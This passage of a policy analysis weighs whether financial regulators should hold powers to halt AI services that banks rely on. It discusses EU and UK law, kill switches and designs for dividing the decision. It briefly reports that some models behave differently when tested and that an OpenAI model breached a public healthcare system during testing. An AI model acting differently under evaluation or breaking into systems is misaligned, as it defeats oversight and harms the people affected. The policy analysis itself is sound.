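The European Commission saw the June order as further evidence that Europe needs more technological sovereignty, meaning more control over the technology it depends on. Rees similarly called for Britain to develop its own AI infrastructure, models and skills so that it doesn't rely fully on American technology. The law firm Mishcon de Reya questioned whether the order was neutral oversight, because Anthropic had earlier refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The firm doesn't show that this dispute caused the order. But if foreign politics can influence such decisions at all, European overseers can't predict a halt by studying the model.

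The main objection to using a European model is that it might be worse. Banks wanted Mythos because of its reputation as the best model for finding security weaknesses, and a bank that chose a weaker model might leave holes that attackers with a stronger one could find. The Decoder reported that European developers have fallen behind and that the region lacks large data centres and the power generation to run them. It also reported that European experts disagreed about what to do after the order. Taxpayers or the banks that bought the European product would have to pay to close the gap.

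Buying European AI would also bring less independence than it seems to. A European model running on an American cloud could still become unavailable if the US government acted against the cloud company. If every bank in Europe moved to the same local developer, they would again share a single point of failure, and a European government could also order a halt.

Buying from suppliers in several countries is cheaper than replacing American ones, and the British government's plan for AI in financial services tends towards this approach. The law firm CMS describes the plan as avoiding protectionism in favour of more diverse supply and more domestic capability. Rees suggested building relationships with AI companies in China and France, but three months later regulators were questioning banks about Chinese-built models. Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds, the Treasury's other AI champion, proposed designating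 AI companies as critical. Designation would give regulators more information about the developers and a power to direct them, but it wouldn't have protected British customers from the June order.

Open-weight models may be the best value for routine work. A bank that has downloaded one can keep running it when its supplier is barred from serving foreigners, although the bank has to pay for the computers and the staff to maintain it. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, which probably matters very little for reading payslips but could remove the whole advantage in finding security weaknesses before attackers do. For that work, a bank that loses the best model would have to fall back on older ones and more security staff.

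## Should financial regulators hold the power to halt AI services?

UK financial regulators can already order the nine designated providers to stop a service, and EU authorities can make their own banks stop using one. The open questions are whether financial regulators should also have power over AI developers that neither regime covers, and whether they should decide alone when a model also serves hospitals and shops. The answers depend partly on who else could act.

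### Other authorities that can stop an AI service

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. A Lead Overseer under DORA cannot fine a provider for rejecting its recommendation.

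The process can take some time. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test the model itself. The Commission may then open a dialogue with the developer and make any commitments it offers binding. A developer normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a decision, except in urgent cases. To demand measures against a systemic risk, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern at EU level. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to public security and society as a whole, so it could cover a model that helps criminals break into banks, but probably not one that misreads payslips for a few dozen lenders. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult financial supervisors first.

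The Act separately makes national financial supervisors the normal enforcing authority for high-risk AI systems that financial firms supply or use in providing financial services, though a country may choose another authority. High-risk uses include scoring people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not detecting fraud. If a system breaks the Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority can give the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it, and can ban it if the company doesn't. A financial supervisor could use this power against a credit-scoring tool that discriminates, but a threat to financial stability is not grounds for using it. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so lenders have few obligations to breach yet.

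The EU's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the security of essential services, gives national cybersecurity authorities powers over cloud companies and data centres. They can order a company to fix a weakness or stop breaking the rules. If it doesn't, they can suspend its certification or authorisation for the service, or ask a court to do so. Suspension works against a company that needs a permit, but general cloud services usually don't need one. NIS2 also covers security, so it does little about a model that is secure but gives wrong answers. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and the Commission opened cases against 23 of them for missing the deadline.

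The UK has no AI regulator, and ministers' powers are narrower than the EU's. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, ministers can restrict telecoms companies' use of particular suppliers, and in 2022 they ordered the companies to remove Huawei equipment from UK 5G networks by the end of 2027. That power doesn't cover AI models that banks buy. Existing cybersecurity regulations let the Information Commissioner require cloud companies to fix security failings. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct the organisations it regulates when national security is at risk, but only once Parliament has passed the bill and ministers have brought the power into force. The power would be better suited to an attack on a cloud company than to a fault in a lending model.

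American agencies have the strongest record of stopping the use of AI systems. The Commerce Department's export controls cut off two Anthropic models worldwide in June 2026. In a 2023 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Under a 1962 law, US bank regulators can also regulate and examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks as if the banks performed them. It is unclear how far that law covers a general-purpose AI model.

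None of these authorities outside finance is responsible for protecting the financial system. If a model from an undesignated developer had a fault that mainly harmed banks, the Commission might consider the fault too small, the cybersecurity authorities might find no security breach, and the Commerce Department would have no reason to act. This gap is the best reason to consider giving financial regulators more power.

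### Who sees the dependence, and who understands the model

Only financial regulators can ask every bank what it uses a model for and what would happen without it. The AI Office can test a model thoroughly and still not know that forty lenders rely on it for the same decision. Regulators are therefore essential to any decision about a halt, but that alone does not mean they should make it.

They also see less than this argument assumes. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA that drew on 140 written submissions. *The Mills Review* (2026) warned that regulators may have limited visibility of how concentrated the supply of models is, which makes it harder to coordinate a response before a disruption. It recommended that the FCA build AI tools to look for patterns across firms almost continuously, with human supervisors still deciding when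 to intervene. If the tools work, a regulator might notice refusal rates rising at twenty lenders in the same week, which no single lender could see.

The objection is that regulators know much less about the models themselves. In her June speech, Breeden wanted central banks to draw on testing by AI security institutes, and asked what would happen if models became harder to evaluate, given evidence that some behave differently in tests. Mills likewise told the FCA to ensure it had the right relationship with the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute can test models but cannot order one off the market.

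Outside expertise may be good enough when a regulator has weeks to decide. But in the first hours of a fault, a regulator that can't find the cause will be tempted to stop the whole service, so a lack of knowledge tends to make a halt broader as well as less accurate.

### Protecting the financial system, and everyone else

Financial regulators have a legal duty to watch over payments and the solvency of lenders, and the public will blame them if a known fault spreads. An AI authority without that duty might treat a bank's loss of its fraud checks as one complaint among hundreds. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Bailey as writing on 30 September that central banks "cannot stand aside" while technological progress settles these questions.

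But the same duty makes financial regulators poor judges of a halt that also affects other sectors. They have no register of a provider's customers outside finance, so even a conscientious regulator would probably underestimate the harm to hospitals. A health regulator would probably underestimate the harm to finance, which is a reason not to let any single-sector regulator stop a service used by many sectors.

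This objection is much weaker if the order applies only to financial firms. When a provider can turn off payslip reading only for lenders, a financial regulator can weigh all the relevant interests. It also has a strong reason to want providers to build in selective shutoffs before anything goes wrong.

### Existing relationships and borrowed powers

The overseers already exchange information with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the other designated companies, and they know whom to contact in an emergency. Another authority might spend the first day finding out which legal entity runs the service. Financial supervisors also have long experience of making unpopular decisions quickly, such as closing failing banks over a weekend.

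These relationships don't extend to independent model developers, and the powers that go with them were written for resilience. The law only partly supports using the UK regime against a model that works as designed but that a regulator considers dangerous. A provider could challenge such use in the Upper Tribunal, and if the regulators lost, they could be in a weaker position during an ordinary outage too.

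Mills recommends a short-term review of the boundary of financial regulation. In the long term, he recommends that the FCA consider asking the government to strengthen its powers under the UK regime, which he describes as "currently restricted to systemic issues". He also suggests giving the FCA direct powers under two other laws, one that lets the Treasury bring specific activities under financial regulation and one on digital markets and consumer protection. The main concern is consumers who take financial advice from chatbots. For example, if a popular chatbot kept recommending an unsuitable pension product, many people could lose money without any bank failing.

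The FCA doesn't have to follow the recommendations, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal. The report quoted Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, who said Mills was asking whether the rules need to evolve, not proposing an immediate crackdown. The review doesn't cover how the FCA would decide to halt a model, which is a significant omission for anyone using it to support a stronger power. It does recommend preparing intervention tools that escalate gradually, with thresholds based on observed harm.

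### Acting early, and the side effects of a known power

Speed is the strongest argument for letting financial regulators decide. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make a financial crisis that once took days or weeks unfold in minutes or hours. A UK regulator can issue a direction the same day, while a committee of ministers, security officials and AI experts might take longer to decide.

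The two economists are nevertheless sceptical of kill switches, because nobody may know how the financial system would work with one of its main engines turned off. According to the Bank of England's February minutes, some members of the UK's AI forum also questioned whether kill switches could unintentionally disrupt critical functions. They discussed how AI agents might shorten the time available for decisions so much that kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to keep up. If so, even a regulator that issues a direction within two hours may be too late, and a limit built into the bank's own software would be more useful.

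People may also react to the power before anyone uses it. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening. Many analysts blamed investors who rushed to sell before the pause locked them in. The prospect of an AI halt could cause a similar rush. If banks heard that a regulator was considering switching off a faulty payments model that afternoon, they would have good reason to send as many payments as possible through it first.

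The comparison has limits, because everyone could watch prices approach the threshold in China's circuit-breaker rule, while a regulator's decision to halt a model would come with less warning. Exchanges in other countries use circuit breakers without such a collapse. A halt should probably follow clear criteria agreed in advance, without a public signal that it is approaching.

A broad power could also discourage companies from selling to banks. Suppose a developer earns £20 million a year from UK financial firms and thinks there is a 2% chance each year that a regulator will order a halt:

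- If the order could stop the model for every customer worldwide, at a cost of £1.5 billion, the expected cost is £30 million a year, and the developer would do better to stop selling to UK finance.
- If the order could stop it only for UK financial firms, and for one month, the developer would lose about £1.7 million of sales. The expected cost is then about £33,000 a year, which is too small to matter.

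The risk to supply therefore comes almost entirely from how broadly a direction can apply. UK law doesn't expressly limit directions to services for financial customers, so Parliament could remove much of this concern by adding that limit.

### What the main parties want

The Treasury Committee has pressed hardest for regulators to get and use powers over technology suppliers, but it mainly fears outages. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said in April that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. The committee had already demanded that the Treasury designate major AI and cloud providers. Hillier was talking about the damage an outage at a major provider could do. A blanket halt would deliberately cause much the same damage, so her argument supports oversight much better than halting services.

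The Bank of England's position has moved during 2026. Gerace, Roux and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK banks, sector supervisors eye AI cyber risks amid resistance to regulate* that, at the end of May, the Bank and the FCA said they were not looking to regulate AI in the sector because the technology was developing so quickly. A month later, Breeden said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Seers (2026) described this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Breeden suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed and raised the idea of market-wide limits on trading, but she did not propose a power to switch off AI services.

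Bailey came closer to supporting such a power in September, when he wanted an agreed way for regulators and policymakers to test self-improving models and intervene in them (Lyon, 2026, *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise*). OpenAI had just paused testing of its most advanced model after the model breached Australia's public healthcare system. Popowicz (2026) used a stronger headline, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. In the passages that Ingham quotes, Bailey calls for "rigorous model testing" before and after release, so that intervention is "both possible and effective", and says formal regulation is not the right place to start. Starting with testing is sensible, but it leaves open who would intervene. In an earlier public letter, *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey had called for stronger international coordination on testing,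 which suggests he doesn't expect the Bank to do it alone.

The FCA is more cautious. It told MPs that it had avoided traditional rules and guidance on AI because the technology was changing so quickly. When Mills reported in July, the FCA again defended an approach based on principles and outcomes. Seeking a power to ban individual models would be odd for a regulator that avoids detailed AI rules, though the FCA could reasonably want one for emergencies.

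Banks mostly want to keep the present system. Mills found that firms didn't want the regulatory system changed, but did want clearer guidance on how it applies to AI. They also wanted responsibility to stay with named senior managers at licensed firms. That is hard to reconcile with a regulator being able to switch off a bank's model, because a manager can hardly answer for a service that someone else has stopped. Breeden told MPs in April that industry roundtables had also supported the PRA's existing framework. Banks have an interest in avoiding new rules, so their support is weak evidence that the framework would cope with a fast-moving fault.

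Model developers have said more about controlling AI than about financial regulators' role in it. Lyon reports that Anthropic has called for a joint effort to "pace the frontier", which concerns how quickly companies build more powerful models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment on the Mills review, according to Insurance Journal. Their conduct suggests they are willing to stop their own models when they see a danger. That is much more reassuring for cyberattacks than for credit errors, which a developer might never notice.

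### Three ways to divide the decision

One option is to let financial regulators decide when to halt an AI service. The UK already does this for designated providers, and Mills's proposals could take it further. This approach is fast and makes clear who is responsible. Its weakness is that a halt could also affect other sectors, and the regulator would then be putting other people's money or health at risk to protect the financial system.

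The case for this design would be strongest if regulators could show, in an unannounced exercise, that they could identify most of a model's financial users within hours and choose the right functions to stop. It would also be stronger if real faults turned out to affect mainly products built for finance, and if providers had a record of refusing reasonable requests, because regulators don't need compulsory powers over companies that cooperate.

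Under the second design, financial regulators would advise another authority, which would make the decision. In the EU, that authority could be the Commission acting under Article 93, with a formal duty to hear the European financial authorities. The UK would have to choose or create an authority, perhaps a minister advised by the AI Security Institute. The decision-maker could also hear from health, energy and transport regulators, but the decision would take longer and might get the financial part wrong.

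A simple example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose someone proposes halting an AI service ten times over several years. Eight of the faults are real and cost £2 million an hour until the service stops. The other two are false alarms, and each unnecessary halt costs £30 million. A financial regulator acting alone halts the service within an hour every time. Another authority takes six hours but rejects both false alarms.

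| | Financial regulator decides | Another authority decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage before the halt, eight real faults | 8 × 1 hour × £2m = £16m | 8 × 6 hours × £2m = £96m |
| Two unnecessary halts | 2 × £30m = £60m | None |
| Total | £76m | £96m |

The financial regulator does better here, despite making two bad mistakes. If the model also served hospitals and each unnecessary halt cost £50 million, the financial regulator's total cost would rise to £116 million, and the other authority would do better. The two designs are equal when an unnecessary halt costs £40 million. The more customers a service has outside finance, the more it is worth waiting for an authority that can take them all into account. The other authority would also lose its advantage if it rejected real faults as well as false ones, which could well happen while few officials anywhere have experience of such decisions.

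Records of false alarms would therefore be the most useful evidence for this design. Regulators could easily collect some by noting, each time they consider intervening in a model, what they would have ordered and whether the fault was real. Figures on how much of each service's use is outside finance would also help.

Under the third design, financial regulators could veto another authority's order to halt a service if the halt would threaten financial stability. UK law has a precedent in section 3I of the Financial Services and Markets Act, which lets the PRA tell the FCA not to use certain powers against a bank or insurer if using them might threaten the stability of the financial system. Section 3I doesn't cover orders to cloud companies, but Parliament could write a similar rule that does.

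A veto suits the regulators' strengths better than a power to halt, because they know what losing a service would do to banks and would not have to diagnose the model. But it would not bind a foreign government, so it would not have helped in June 2026. Like any delay that an overseer can insist on, it would also leave hospitals and power companies exposed while banks got their fallbacks running.

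The case for a veto would be stronger if tests showed that banks usually need a few more hours than other authorities would give them, and that most halts concern dangers that build up slowly. A veto would do little good if banks' fallbacks usually work immediately, and it would be too risky if the typical danger is an attack in progress.

On present evidence, the best arrangement is probably for financial regulators to decide on halts limited to financial firms, where they know most of what matters and mistakes are easier to reverse, and for another authority to decide on halts that reach other sectors. Financial regulators should have a right to be heard within hours on those wider halts. Instead of a full veto, they could ask the other authority for a short delay, which it could refuse, as would also suit a halt by the provider itself. These rules would fit well in the joint response plan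 for AI incidents that Mills recommends, which would include agreed roles and criteria for escalation. He wants the authorities to test the plan in exercises, with foreign counterparts where relevant, and those exercises could supply much of the missing evidence.
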